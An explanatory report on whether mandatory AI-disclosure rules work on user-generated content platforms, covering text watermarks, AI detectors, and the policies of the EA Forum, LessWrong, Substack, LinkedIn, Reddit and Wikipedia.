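# Do mandatory AI disclosure rules work on platforms for user-generated content?

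## What a disclosure rule is and how to tell whether it works

A user-generated content platform is a site or app where users create the posts, such as Reddit, Substack, LinkedIn or TikTok. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write a passable post in seconds, and many of these platforms have responded with disclosure rules. A disclosure rule requires AI-made content to carry a notice that AI made it. The author may provide the notice by adding a sentence or ticking a box (self-disclosure), or the platform may attach a label regardless of what the author said (a platform-applied label). Some rules cover only realistic images and video, while others also cover written posts.

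A forum member with an argument to make and little time might type a dozen bullet points into Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, ask for an essay, change a few sentences and post the result. Until July 2026, the EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for people in the effective altruism movement, required authors to say at the top of such posts that a model had drafted the text. A statement from the author is one of four possible sources of a label.

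### Four sources of a label

The earliest trace comes from the AI tool. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A random number normally determines which word the model picks. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone who holds the key can count how often the words in the finished text agree with it.

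Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates the count with a 55-word paragraph in which eight words could easily have been different. The watermarked version matches the key at seven of those eight places, while ordinary writing matches at four by chance. If each place has an even chance of matching, about one unmarked paragraph in 28 would match at seven or more, so a single paragraph is weak evidence. The same match rate over a whole essay would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

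The mark stays in the text when the author copies it into the forum's editor, and her few changes probably leave it detectable. The forum's moderators may still be unable to detect it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, detection is in private preview for eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and forums are not among its examples. Claude's key also works only on Claude's text. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024, as Every notes, but it uses its own key.

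The author's declaration comes next. It takes little effort, and only the author knows how she wrote the piece. But it is reliable only if she is honest and reads the rule correctly. Moderators at the EA Forum saw both kinds of failure. Some members who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added disclosures that nobody had asked for. Others began low-effort generated posts by claiming that they had substantially edited the text.

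In July 2026 the forum therefore dropped the requirement and turned to a detector, software that estimates from the content alone whether AI made it. A detector has no key, so it looks for habits of wording. The forum now runs every new post through Pangram, a commercial detector, and labels it partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or leaves it unlabeled. The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. An author can see the label while drafting and can dispute it, but the software can't reconstruct how she worked. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that human prose may resemble a model's output, and that an author may revise a model's draft until it resembles ordinary human writing.

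Readers are the last source. In July 2026 LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" option to the menu on each post ("slop" is the common word for low-quality AI content). The company's product chief said the reports help tune its models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). Substack readers can request a Pangram scan of any text longer than 100 words, according to Net Influencer's *Substack Launches AI-Detection Tools With Pangram to Flag AI Generated Content*.

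Readers' suspicions are rough evidence of AI use, and Atlassian, a software company, warns members of its support forum against acting on a gut feeling or on stock phrases such as "I hope this helps". Readers can also become more suspicious over time. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) followed a Reddit community whose members judge together whether an item is real. The odds that they would mistake a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month. That finding concerns AI-generated media rather than written posts, but growing suspicion of AI does not seem specific to pictures.

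### Why text is harder than images or video

An image file can carry provenance data, which records how the image was made. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When Claude produces a PNG or JPEG, it adds a small signed note to the file's metadata. Any platform that supports the standard can read the note, so it doesn't have to judge from the picture itself whether AI made it. A screenshot or re-saved copy loses the note. An essay pasted from a chat window into a text box never has one, because there is no file to hold it.

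The remaining option is a watermark in the words themselves. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that a watermark's strength depends on the entropy of the output, which is roughly how much freedom the generator has at each step. Pictures and sound recordings offer a great deal of freedom, text offers less, and factual text offers less still. In a sentence that names Isaac Newton's most famous book, for example, the word after "Principia" has to be "Mathematica", so the watermarking key has no choice of words to influence.

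The second difficulty is that people often mix their own writing with a model's. One post may go through a human draft, a model's rewrite of two paragraphs, more human changes and a translation. A watermark depends on who chose the words, not who had the ideas. According to Anthropic, if Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the changes may be too few to detect. If it translates a post that a person wrote unaided, the whole translation carries the mark, because the model chose every word. Anthropic says a check cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release that staff drafted and Claude only translated or tidied could carry an AI signature.

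### AI-generated and AI-assisted

People usually sort these cases by how much a model contributed. A post is AI-generated if a model wrote all or most of it, and AI-assisted if a person wrote it with a model's help. Four examples, ordered from the least model involvement to the most, show when these terms are easy or hard to apply.

| What the author did | Who chose the words | Usual term | Trace of a text watermark |
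|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a post and had a model correct the spelling | The author | AI-assisted | Little or none |
| Wrote a post in Portuguese and had a model translate it | The model, following the author's sentences | AI-assisted | Full |
| Gave a model an outline and posted its essay with small changes | Mostly the model | AI-generated | Nearly full |
| Typed a one-line request and posted the answer | The model | AI-generated | Full |

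A person did all the thinking behind the translated post, and most people would call it assisted, but a watermark check can't distinguish it from the post that someone produced with a one-line request.

Platforms define AI content differently, and even a careful definition leaves some cases unclear. LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI, published such a definition in March 2026. It counts text as AI output if a model wrote it, or if a person wrote it and a model then "substantially" revised it. Light editing does not count, and neither do facts or arguments that a model helped to find. Neel Nanda, a regular contributor, asked whether the rule covered posts that are dictated, run through Gemini with instructions to preserve the speaker's voice, and then edited by a person. On a literal reading, it covered several of Nanda's most popular posts. The moderators replied that the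 posts were fine, partly because their detector had scored each one zero.

These borderline cases reflect a disagreement about what readers want to know. In the discussion below the EA Forum policy, one member cared about who had written the words, because they wanted to be sure of talking to a person without an AI in between. Another replied that this test catches the wrong people. Under it, someone can adopt a model's faulty reasoning, reword it and owe no disclosure, while an author who has checked every claim and reworked a model's phrasing many times must disclose. A label about wording helps the first reader but does very little for the second. A vaguer label doesn't help either. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) observes that saying only that the author used AI leaves out what the model did, how much of the text it affected and whether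 anyone reviewed the result.

### How common AI text is

The base rate is the share of posts that really are AI-generated. A disclosure rule faces different problems when these posts are rare than when they make up half the feed. The most direct figures for platforms come from Pangram, which makes an AI detector. In April 2026 it released a browser extension that scans posts as people scroll, and users who agreed to share their results supplied about a million posts of at least 50 words from LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit. Pangram classified 41% of LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words as fully AI-generated, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. Reddit had the lowest rate of the five, which PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* gives as 4.4%. The article also reports that 11.6% of the Reddit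 posts that start a thread were classified as AI-written, while 98% of replies were classified as human.

These numbers depend on the accuracy of Pangram's own detector. The company puts its false positive rate, the share of human-made items wrongly flagged as AI, at one in 10,000. Its chief executive, Max Spero, calls the results a lower bound, arguing that people who install an AI detector probably avoid AI posts already. He may be right, but some people presumably install one because they see so many AI posts, which would push the figure up.

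Researchers outside Pangram have measured AI text on the wider web, but their results are hard to reconcile. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language webpages in July 2026, and on more than a third of the pages that had appeared since the release of ChatGPT. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) put the share at about 24% of all webpages in August. The gap is probably due to method. The Pew team counted the pages that one detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues counted any page with AI-generated or AI-edited text and corrected for the detectors' misses and false alarms. Language does not explain the gap, because the second study found more AI text in English than in other languages. Both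 teams relied on an open version of Pangram's model, so neither study is a fully independent check on the company, and both measured webpages rather than forum posts.

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) used a different detector and found much lower numbers for an earlier period. It examined longer Reddit comments from 2022 to 2024 and counted only those the detector rated at least 99% likely to be machine-generated. AI text was marginal overall and reached at most 9% in some communities in some months. Because the threshold is so strict, these figures are best read as a minimum. Together, the estimates suggest that AI text is common in long professional posts and rare in Reddit replies, but the overall share could be off by a factor of two.

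### Five tests of a disclosure rule

People who say that a disclosure rule works, or doesn't, often have different things in mind. Five tests cover most of them.

1. Authors comply. Of the people who post AI-generated text, a large share say so, and they say so truthfully.
2. Labels are accurate. Few AI-generated posts go without a label, and few human posts wrongly get one.
3. Readers judge better. With the labels in place, people make sounder decisions about what to read and believe, including when a post has no label.
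4. Honest authors are not punished. Someone who admits to using a model does no worse than someone who used it in the same way and kept quiet, and people who wrote every word themselves don't have to fight off accusations.
5. The community's trust holds. Members go on posting, reading and taking one another at their word.

A rule can pass one of these tests and fail another. Under the EA Forum's old rule, conscientious members complied, and some disclosed more than it required. This made the labels less informative, because a note at the top could mean a generated essay or a spelling check. Accurate labels can also mislead. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac et al., 2026), which is about images and video, cites studies in which labels lowered belief in true claims that came with AI content and raised belief in misleading AI content that had no label.

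The first and fourth tests conflict whenever disclosure puts the author at a disadvantage. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) found, in nearly a million LinkedIn posts, that an author's more heavily AI-written posts drew slightly more reactions and comments than the same author's other posts. This is a correlation, and much of it is explained by the AI posts being longer, but an author who sees engagement rise has little reason to add a notice that might lower it. Some of the disadvantage may be deliberate. The moderator who wrote the EA Forum's policy told members that it was partly meant to make using AI for final drafting slightly more burdensome. By that standard, a rule that scores badly on the fourth test is partly working as intended, and anyone who also wants high compliance needs another way to get it,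 such as a detector.

Detectors make the fifth test relevant. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) reports that when Substack introduced its scans, one writer there called the arrangement "guilty until proven human". Some critics thought the tool was inaccurate, and a low error rate would answer that objection, but it would not satisfy a writer who objects to having to prove anything.

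## Four views on making disclosure mandatory

A platform could require authors to prove that they are human, which some writers resent. It could also take authors' word for how they wrote, judge the text regardless of the tools used, or forbid AI text altogether. All four policies have thoughtful defenders, who disagree partly about facts, such as how many authors would tell the truth, and partly about why people visit these platforms.

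### Authors must disclose

Moderators at the EA Forum chose mandatory disclosure after rejecting two simpler policies. They called a ban on generated text the "authoritarian" option, and objected that some writers find models very helpful for getting their ideas across and some readers don't mind the result. The "laissez-faire" option was to allow everything and let members vote bad posts down, but those votes come only after readers have spent time on a post. The policy's author had seen many posts that looked like good essays but, on closer reading, contained a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas or none. The moderators' "liberal" option was to make low-quality posts less visible, require authors to disclose AI use, and let each reader decide what to read.

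This is why the forum wanted the notice at the top. One member complained that an essay's first line should draw the reader in, and suggested putting the notice after the introduction or at the end. The moderator replied that disclosure is for the reader, and a reader who sees the notice halfway through may already have wasted a lot of attention.

The member who wanted to be sure of talking to a person thought readers have a right to know whose words they are reading, even when the post is good. Votes can sort good research from bad because anyone can inspect an argument, but nobody can tell from reading a post who chose the words. The member compared undisclosed AI writing to publishing an article in which a research assistant wrote half the sentences, which would be dishonest unless the author said so.

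TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay that influenced LessWrong's moderators when they wrote their own rule, gives the fullest explanation of why it matters who chose the words. TsviBT argues that readers should not treat two identical texts alike if the people who published them followed different trains of thought, because readers take a public statement as an assertion. They assume that the author believes it, that she formed the belief in a way that usually leads to true beliefs, and that she will answer questions about it. She also stakes some of her reputation on it. If she turns out to be wrong about crop rotation, readers will trust her less on farming.

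Readers also need to trace claims to their source. In TsviBT's example, David decides the group should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both rely on what Eve told them, David has one source rather than two. Generated text makes it easy to mistake one source for several, since ten members who paste answers from the same chatbot look like ten people who agree.

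TsviBT writes that a model's text would not be the testimony of the person who posted it even if the model had a mind, so the argument doesn't require models to be stupid or mindless. LessWrong's moderators rely on this narrower point about testimony. They compare unmarked AI text to plagiarism, which steals credit and also misinforms readers about what the poster believes. If asked why she is so confident about a sentence, the poster may reread it and realize she isn't confident about it.

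The testimony argument is strongest for personal experience, expert opinion and other claims that readers can't easily check. It matters less when readers don't have to trust the author. A computer-checked proof, for example, is equally good whoever wrote it. TsviBT also concedes that the argument weakens as a person changes more of the text.

Governments want labels for a different reason. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents them as protection for the public, because they help people recognise what AI has generated or altered and so reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. The forum members worry more about wasted time and about whom they are talking to. An AI-generated essay that was accurate but dull would bother them a good deal, though it would hardly deceive anyone about the world.

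Any rule that relies on self-disclosure is vulnerable to authors who lie, and the authors readers most want to identify often have the most to gain from silence. Webb-Davies, in *AI disclosure maybe it's nunya*, writes that people "will understandably hide what they know will be used against them". If only conscientious authors comply, the rule marks only them, and other authors' AI-generated work passes as human-written.

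### Platforms should measure, not ask

Academic publishing is a discouraging precedent. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University examined more than 75,000 research papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 declared the use of AI writing tools, although 70% of journals had clear rules on the matter. Many of those papers probably involved no AI, so the more telling figure, reported in Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed*, is that one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed statistical evidence of it. Journal articles differ from forum posts, and a tick box that a platform shows to every author may work better than a line in a journal's instructions. Still, researchers rarely disclosed AI use even though they publish under their own names, which is a reason to doubt that anonymous posters will.

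Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, announced its Pangram scans in July 2026 in a post called "Against Claudefishing". Claudefishing is when a reader admires a post for its human voice and then discovers that a bot wrote it. McPhee (2026), in *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature*, quotes Best as saying that the problem is a mismatch between what readers expect and what they get. Best does not object to the model itself. "But when I want Claude's opinion, I'll ask Claude," he wrote, as quoted in The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’*. He also argued that general suspicion threatens the livelihoods of all writers, including those who use AI with care. Letting readers check individual posts gives them less reason to suspect every post.

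Substack still encourages authors to add a "How I make this" statement, which readers see alongside the scan. One author used it to explain that English was not her first language and that AI edited her prose without changing the substance. Such a statement gives context that the scan's percentage lacks, and readers can check it against the scan. Substack told 404 Media that scans don't affect which posts it helps people discover (*Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*).

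The newsletter writer Alberto, in *On Substack-Pangram Partnership*, calls the arrangement a sort of "externally enforceable disclosure". An author who would never admit to using AI now knows that readers can check. Alberto accepts that the detector will sometimes accuse innocent people, and says he would accept that harm himself to have a site without slop. He thinks newcomers who find a site full of slop won't come back.

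Detection can also allow a rule to be more permissive. In *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection*, a post on Pangram's blog, the teacher Nicholson (2025) argues that schools need detection before they can bring AI into lessons, because they have to distinguish help from abuse. He says the teachers who seek out good detectors are usually those who most want to use AI. His argument about classrooms also applies to a forum that wants to permit edited posts and discourage generated ones.

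Both companies make money from this view. CJR reports that Pangram raised nine million dollars through a venture capital firm in July 2026, the month of the Substack launch. Requarth points out in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that four Pangram employees co-wrote a widely reported study that used Pangram's detector to examine AI text in American newspapers. Substack is betting that subscribers and sponsors will pay for verifiably human work, according to Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans* (2026). This doesn't make their reasoning wrong, but it is a good reason to prefer accuracy figures from people who don't sell detectors.

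Critics doubt that detection can keep working. The developer Perry Metzger argued that anyone with access to a detector can train a model to evade it. The researcher Mor Naaman said that if readers scan posts with a detector, writers will scan their own drafts too and revise them until they pass.

Even a detector that nobody could fool would not show everything a writer contributed. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, describes a contributor who ran a report through the detector Pangram. It correctly put the AI share at 9% but picked out the wrong passages. Monica Hebert, a seventy-year-old Substack writer who uses AI, objected that no scan can show who had the original thought, lived the experience or rewrote the ending. Better software might find the right passages, but it would not resolve Hebert's objection. Hybrid Horizons' *The Wrong Seam* argues that accuracy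 makes the problem worse: "A weak detector gets ignored. A strong one gets believed." Readers may then trust the number over the author's own account.

The effect of a detector depends partly on what happens after a positive result. Nicholson compares an AI detector to a metal detector, where a positive result leads to a conversation rather than an arrest. Tech Trenches' *Substack AI detector who pays* replies to a similar comparison by Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero. It argues that an airport scanner alerts an operator, who opens the bag before anything happens to the traveller, while Substack shows the score directly to readers without anyone checking it first. Authors can report a mistaken scan or switch scanning off for a post, but readers then see a notice that detection is unavailable and may draw their own conclusions.

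### Judge the post, not the tool

If neither a declaration nor a score reveals how much care went into a post, a platform could try to judge the care directly. The essayist Gwern proposed in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* that LessWrong allow AI text only after a person has improved it, unless it is presented as a sample of a model's writing. An author would have to check that the references exist and support the claims, fix any errors, and make sure the model's edits were improvements.

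Gwern argues that a comment should never take much less effort to write than to read, because readers give it their attention in the belief that its author tried to make it worthwhile. Anyone can paste a question into a chatbot, so a member who posts the raw answer saves nobody any work. Gwern would treat such comments as spam and ban the people who post them. This policy is strict, but it doesn't require authors who have done the work to disclose their tools.

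LessWrong adopted a similar policy in March 2025 and replaced it a year later with labelled sections for AI text. Its moderators said they had enforced the old rules mostly consistently on new members and very inconsistently on established ones. Neel Nanda, whose dictated posts seemed to fall under the new rule, objected that it treated many kinds of AI help alike, though they involved very different amounts of human work. He thought the format suggested that the text was slop readers should ignore. He said that if the rule had applied to his earlier posts, he would have broken it or published them on a personal blog. Losing posts like his, or teaching their authors not to disclose AI help, would be a serious drawback of the labelling rule.

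Defenders of the LessWrong rule argue that a graded label, from light help to full generation, wouldn't solve this, because a note that a post is half AI-written doesn't tell readers which half to treat as the author's word. They are also wary of letting authors promise to stand behind every sentence, because in their experience people are surprisingly bad at judging whether they do.

Other writers think the author's name on a text is enough, without a disclosure of AI use. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *If It's Good Writing, So What if They Used AI?* (2026) summarises an essay by Abi Awomosu, who thinks the important question is whether the writer's own perspective and critical thinking shaped the core of the piece. Webb-Davies looks past signs of AI to the content, as a generous reader does with spelling mistakes, and holds whoever signed the text accountable for it. Under the testimony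 argument, the author is also accountable for the text, but the two views differ over whether signing a model's sentences is enough to make them the author's own assertions.

Judging each post on its merits brings back the problem that led the EA Forum to reject voting alone. In a discussion on *midtermist12's quick takes*, one member argued that compelling content deserves similar scrutiny whether or not it shows signs of AI. Another replied that a long, structured text used to be evidence that its writer knew something about the topic and had worked at it. Models have made such text very easy to produce, so readers can no longer use length and structure as a shortcut. Alberto adds that readers who reject AI text can't tell how careful its author was, and with limited time they choose writers whose effort is evident.

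A platform can save some of that time by judging accounts instead of posts. One LessWrong member suggested applying the strict rules only to people below a certain karma score, a running total of other members' votes. A good record takes a while to build and is some evidence of how a person uses their tools. But the policy is hard on newcomers, and people can also build a record easily by posting generated comments. Gwern likens people who post them to spammers who farm karma to sell the account.

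### Forbid AI text where people are the point

Some communities avoid this sorting by banning AI text. According to Pangram's blog, the Reddit community r/writing describes itself as a place for human-created writing and forbids generative AI. The ban makes sense if members come to practise writing and meet others who do, because even a good generated story defeats that purpose.

The EA Forum member who cared about whose words they were reading said they would go further than the forum's disclosure rule, for a more general reason. They see the quality of the ideas as only half of what a forum offers, and contact between minds as the other half. They also find AI prose samey and think that quirky, strong voices keep people interested. A label lets such a reader skip AI-written posts, but it can't replace the people who would otherwise have written them.

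The case for a ban is different on sites where people come for reliable knowledge. TsviBT observes that most people who don't know much about seventeenth-century Spain will just say so. Models were much less likely to do that in 2025, and when TsviBT tried them on reproductive biology, they routinely gave misleading or outdated summaries. On a question-and-answer site, people who don't know the answer usefully stay silent. If every question gets a fluent generated reply, readers lose that signal, and the asker could have consulted a chatbot anyway. Unlike the wish to talk to people, this reason for a ban weakens as models get better at facts and at admitting ignorance.

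The blogging platform Medium chose a milder sanction. According to The Decoder's *Blogging portal Medium bans AI content*, it leaves fully AI-generated stories online but won't distribute them beyond the writer's own network. Medium's Scott Lamb defended the policy by saying that even the best AI text is bland and lacks human wisdom. His objection is to the quality of the text, so it too could stop applying if models improve.

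A ban most hurts people who need help to write. The Tech Trenches author writes in English as a third language and has used Grammarly, a writing assistant, since 2021. The author's habits haven't changed, but what counted as text editing in 2021 now counts as AI assistance. A reader of Alberto's post made a similar objection on behalf of an autistic child and of people whose disabilities make typing difficult. A ban is also no easier to enforce than a disclosure rule, because people who would lie in a disclosure would also ignore a ban. A careful author who would have disclosed has to leave the platform, give up the tool or hide its use.

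### Five questions that divide them

Evidence can't fully settle this disagreement. The EA Forum member who wanted unfiltered human contact called it "almost axiomatic", and no measurement of post quality would change that member's mind. But the case for each policy also depends on facts. The questions below restate the five tests of a disclosure rule, with the views that each answer would support.

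1. Do authors comply? If most people who post AI text say so truthfully, mandatory self-disclosure is enough, and platforms have little reason to inspect anyone. If few do, the case for measurement grows, and so does the case for judging posts without asking about tools. Low compliance also counts against a ban, which depends on the same people's honesty unless the platform can catch them.

2. Does honesty cost too much? If a notice costs a careful author little, requiring one is fair. If it costs her many readers, a self-disclosure rule rewards authors who hide. Measurement spreads the cost to people who would have kept quiet, while judging the post removes it. Supporters of a ban may welcome a high cost, since it pushes people to write for themselves.

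3. Can software tell? Reliable detection would make both measurement and bans enforceable. If it works only for wholly generated text, a platform could still limit that text, but it couldn't fairly grade the mixed posts in between. If it fails on ordinary posts, platforms must either trust authors or judge what they wrote.

4. Do labels help readers? If people use labels to choose what to read and which claims to check, both self-disclosure and platform-applied labels do their job. If they mark down every labelled post alike, or trust unlabelled posts too much, that favours judging each post on its merits. A ban needs no labels, but readers may then put too much trust in everything the site publishes.

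5. Does trust rise? If members relax once they can see or check how others write, that favours disclosure and measurement. If they start to accuse one another, a platform would do better to keep attention on the content. A ban has the most to gain where people value a place because only humans write there, and the most to lose if they discover that many of the posts came from a model.

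## What platforms require of people who post AI-written text

Few text platforms make authors declare their use of AI. As of late 2026, LessWrong still does, while the EA Forum and Substack rely on a detector. LinkedIn shows low-quality AI posts to fewer people. Reddit labels automated accounts but leaves the rules on AI writing to its communities. English Wikipedia bans most AI writing.

### LessWrong: authors mark the passage

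LessWrong requires authors to put AI-written text in a special block with a header that names the model, so one post can alternate between the author's own paragraphs and a model's. The rule also covers text that a model "substantially" revised. In replies to members, moderators have said this roughly means rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs, rather than suggesting changes to a few scattered sentences. Authors don't need the block if they move a section earlier on a model's advice, or if a model transcribes a dictated post and edits it only lightly. They do need it for wording borrowed from a model, although one member wondered whether that covered a three-word phrase picked up in a conversation with a chatbot.

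The moderators also use software that scans posts for AI text and automatically rejects any that score above a set threshold. This check applied only to new members until March 2026, when the moderators extended it to established members and said they would also lower the threshold. An author who has used AI heavily but stands behind every sentence can write to the moderators before publishing and ask to skip the blocks. The moderator who suggested this admitted it would be a bit of a pain for everyone involved.

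Honest marking doesn't guarantee publication. The policy is close to a complete ban for first-time posters, and moderators are unlikely to approve a newcomer's post that consists mostly of marked blocks. In practice, the blocks are useful mainly to people who already have a record on the site.

Several LessWrong members could also hardly see the first version of the block, which differed from ordinary text mainly in its typeface. One thought that only the opening paragraph of a long block came from the model. Another reads the site through a feed reader, which drops the formatting, so the disclosure vanished. Neel Nanda, by contrast, found the format intrusive. A label has to be noticeable without being so intrusive that careful authors won't put up with it.

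### The EA Forum and Substack: software makes the estimate

The EA Forum's first rule required only a one-line disclosure in plain text, because the moderators thought LessWrong's boxes were too onerous. Some readers still got tired of seeing that line on so many posts, and one suggested a colour code instead. A moderator replied that newcomers wouldn't know what the colours meant.

Automatic labels replaced this line on 3 July 2026. They read "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". Readers see only the label, not Pangram's score, so a small error in the score will usually leave the label unchanged. The moderators had already been using Pangram privately to decide which authors should have disclosed AI use. The EA Forum announcement calls it "remarkably accurate" for that purpose but gives no count of its mistakes. An author who disagrees with a label can email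 the moderators or report her own post with an explanation, and a person then reviews the case.

The label carries no penalty. The moderators punish poor quality and bad conduct, and they give examples of each. If someone has a model turn an outline into an essay, posts it unedited and the result is bad, the moderators move it to the author's personal blog, where fewer people will see it. They recommend working an idea back and forth with a model, from spoken notes to bullet points to essay and back again, if the result is good. Both posts might get the same label. A member who feeds popular posts to a model and publishes its thoughtful-sounding replies to build a reputation can expect a ban, under spam rules that predate the AI policy.

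Substack labels a post only when a reader asks. McPhee describes how the reader opens the menu in the post's top right corner and chooses "scan for AI text", after which Pangram's estimate appears as a percentage. The tool covers only text published since its launch on 21 July 2026, according to Engadget's *Substack is adding an AI detection feature*. The writer's "How I make this" statement also appears when someone runs a scan, so readers who don't suspect AI use may never see it.

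These statements have no set format. Among the examples that Substack published, one reads in full "No AI to see here darlings!" Another author explains that he records ten to fifteen minutes of speech, then drafts and revises with a model, and that readers should expect a scan to flag the result. A reader learns much more from that than from a percentage. But the statements are optional, and readers can't easily compare them.

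Substack authors can run the scan on a draft before publishing it. A spokesperson told 404 Media that authors can also remove a result from a published post if they think it is wrong. Substack at first required authors to scan a post before switching the feature off, but it dropped that condition within days, after writers complained. This arrangement is weaker than a disclosure rule in the strict sense, because authors can refuse the check and don't have to disclose anything. Readers therefore can't be sure of finding out whether a post was written with AI.

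### LinkedIn: fewer people see the post

LinkedIn's measures limit how many people see a post, without requiring the author to declare anything or publicly labeling her text. When a member clicks "Seems like AI slop", the post disappears from that member's feed, and LinkedIn privately tells the author that it may have come across as inauthentic, according to TweakTown. If LinkedIn's software classifies a post as slop, the site doesn't delete it but often shows it only to the author's direct contacts, according to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*. Medium similarly limits the distribution of fully generated stories.

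LinkedIn's new classifiers look for posts that are "AI-slop or generally low-quality content", according to a statement by its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, quoted in PetaPixel's *‘Seems Like AI Slop’ Button Added to LinkedIn* (2026). A person who writes business clichés without any help could therefore lose reach, while a well-made essay by Claude might lose none. LinkedIn is judging posts by their quality rather than by the tool used to write them, as Gwern recommends, but it leaves the judging to software and to readers who happen to see the posts.

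Authors can't tell exactly what will count against them. LinkedIn keeps the weight of each report secret and says that several factors play a part, according to TechCentral.ie's *LinkedIn says it has reduced AI slop by 40%*. The secrecy is sensible, because a group of members could otherwise use reports to limit the reach of a rival's posts, but it also prevents an author who gets a notice from working out how much it reduced her reach.

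LinkedIn members clicked the "seems like AI slop" button more than a million times in its first two weeks. Srinivasan said that views of slop were also down 40% from a few weeks earlier (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*). That figure covers only posts that LinkedIn's own software recognises as slop, so the real fall could be smaller if the software misses some.

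LinkedIn is also replacing "enhance your post", a feature that edited members' drafts with AI, with one that proofreads them. For years the company had offered the kind of AI rewriting that its readers now report. Its new approach is close to LessWrong's, which lets a model correct a text but not take over the writing.

### Reddit: a label for the account

On 25 March 2026 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced new rules under the heading "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Accounts that use automation in permitted ways now carry a label. Programs built with Reddit's developer tools are labelled "Developer Platform App", and other automated accounts that developers register or Reddit identifies are labelled "App". According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), the label has appeared on account profiles since 31 March.

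If an unlabelled account behaves like a machine, Reddit may ask for confirmation that a person runs it. The least demanding check Reddit is considering is a passkey, a sign-in method that requires a physical action such as touching a fingerprint reader. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. It says these checks will be rare, and it separately removes about 100,000 spam and bot accounts a day.

Reddit's label does not reliably identify AI-written comments. A person can paste Claude's answers into Reddit from an ordinary account and never need the label. Huffman said that anyone who sees the label will know they are "interacting with a machine, not a person", as Social Media Today quotes him. But according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026), a volunteer moderator who uses a script for routine chores could receive it even if she types all her comments by hand.

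Huffman declined to make a site-wide rule about AI-assisted writing, which he called "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)". He said that votes and volunteer moderators give the site better defences than most, and that slop existed before AI. Each community, or subreddit, can set its own standard.

Those standards can be very strict. On 24 October 2026 the moderators of r/opensource, a community for sharing software whose code anyone may use, banned AI projects. The ban was chiefly about software, but the same announcement excluded posts translated with AI and set conditions on a project's age, number of contributors and existing audience, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers*. Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, also points out that the rules shut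 out people who work alone or don't speak English. After a backlash the moderators promised to review the rules, but three days after the announcement they had not yet reconciled its sweeping terms with the exceptions they said they would make.

Volunteers have to enforce all these local rules, and Reddit now offers them software to help. Its optional Rules Hub uses a language model to check whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rule, whereas the older tool mostly looked for particular words. Moderators choose whether the software flags suspect posts for them or removes them immediately. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, reports that more than 700 communities had tested Rules Hub by August. A community could presumably add a rule against AI writing, but a model that can interpret the rule can't necessarily tell whether AI wrote a post.

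### Wikipedia: a ban with two exceptions

Wikipedia is also a user-generated content platform, since volunteers write and edit it, although its articles carry no author's name. On 20 March 2026, editors of the English edition accepted a policy against using language models to generate or rewrite articles. Their earlier guideline had only prohibited generating new articles from scratch, and many editors saw it as a placeholder. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors discussed the replacement and overwhelmingly supported it. Complaints about AI text had been accumulating, and one editor told 404 Media that the people handling them were "being overwhelmed" (*Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*).

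Wikipedia editors may still ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the condition that a person reviews the changes and the model "does not introduce content of its own". Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles* notes that the policy advises caution because a model asked to tidy a sentence may change its meaning, so that the cited source no longer supports it. LessWrong's moderators also worry that AI editing may change a sentence's meaning, but their concern is that it will misrepresent what the author believes.

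The second exception lets editors use AI to translate articles from other language editions if they know the original language well enough to confirm that the translation is accurate. Other editions can be stricter. The heise online article *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that almost two-thirds of participants in a vote on the German edition backed a comprehensive AI ban.

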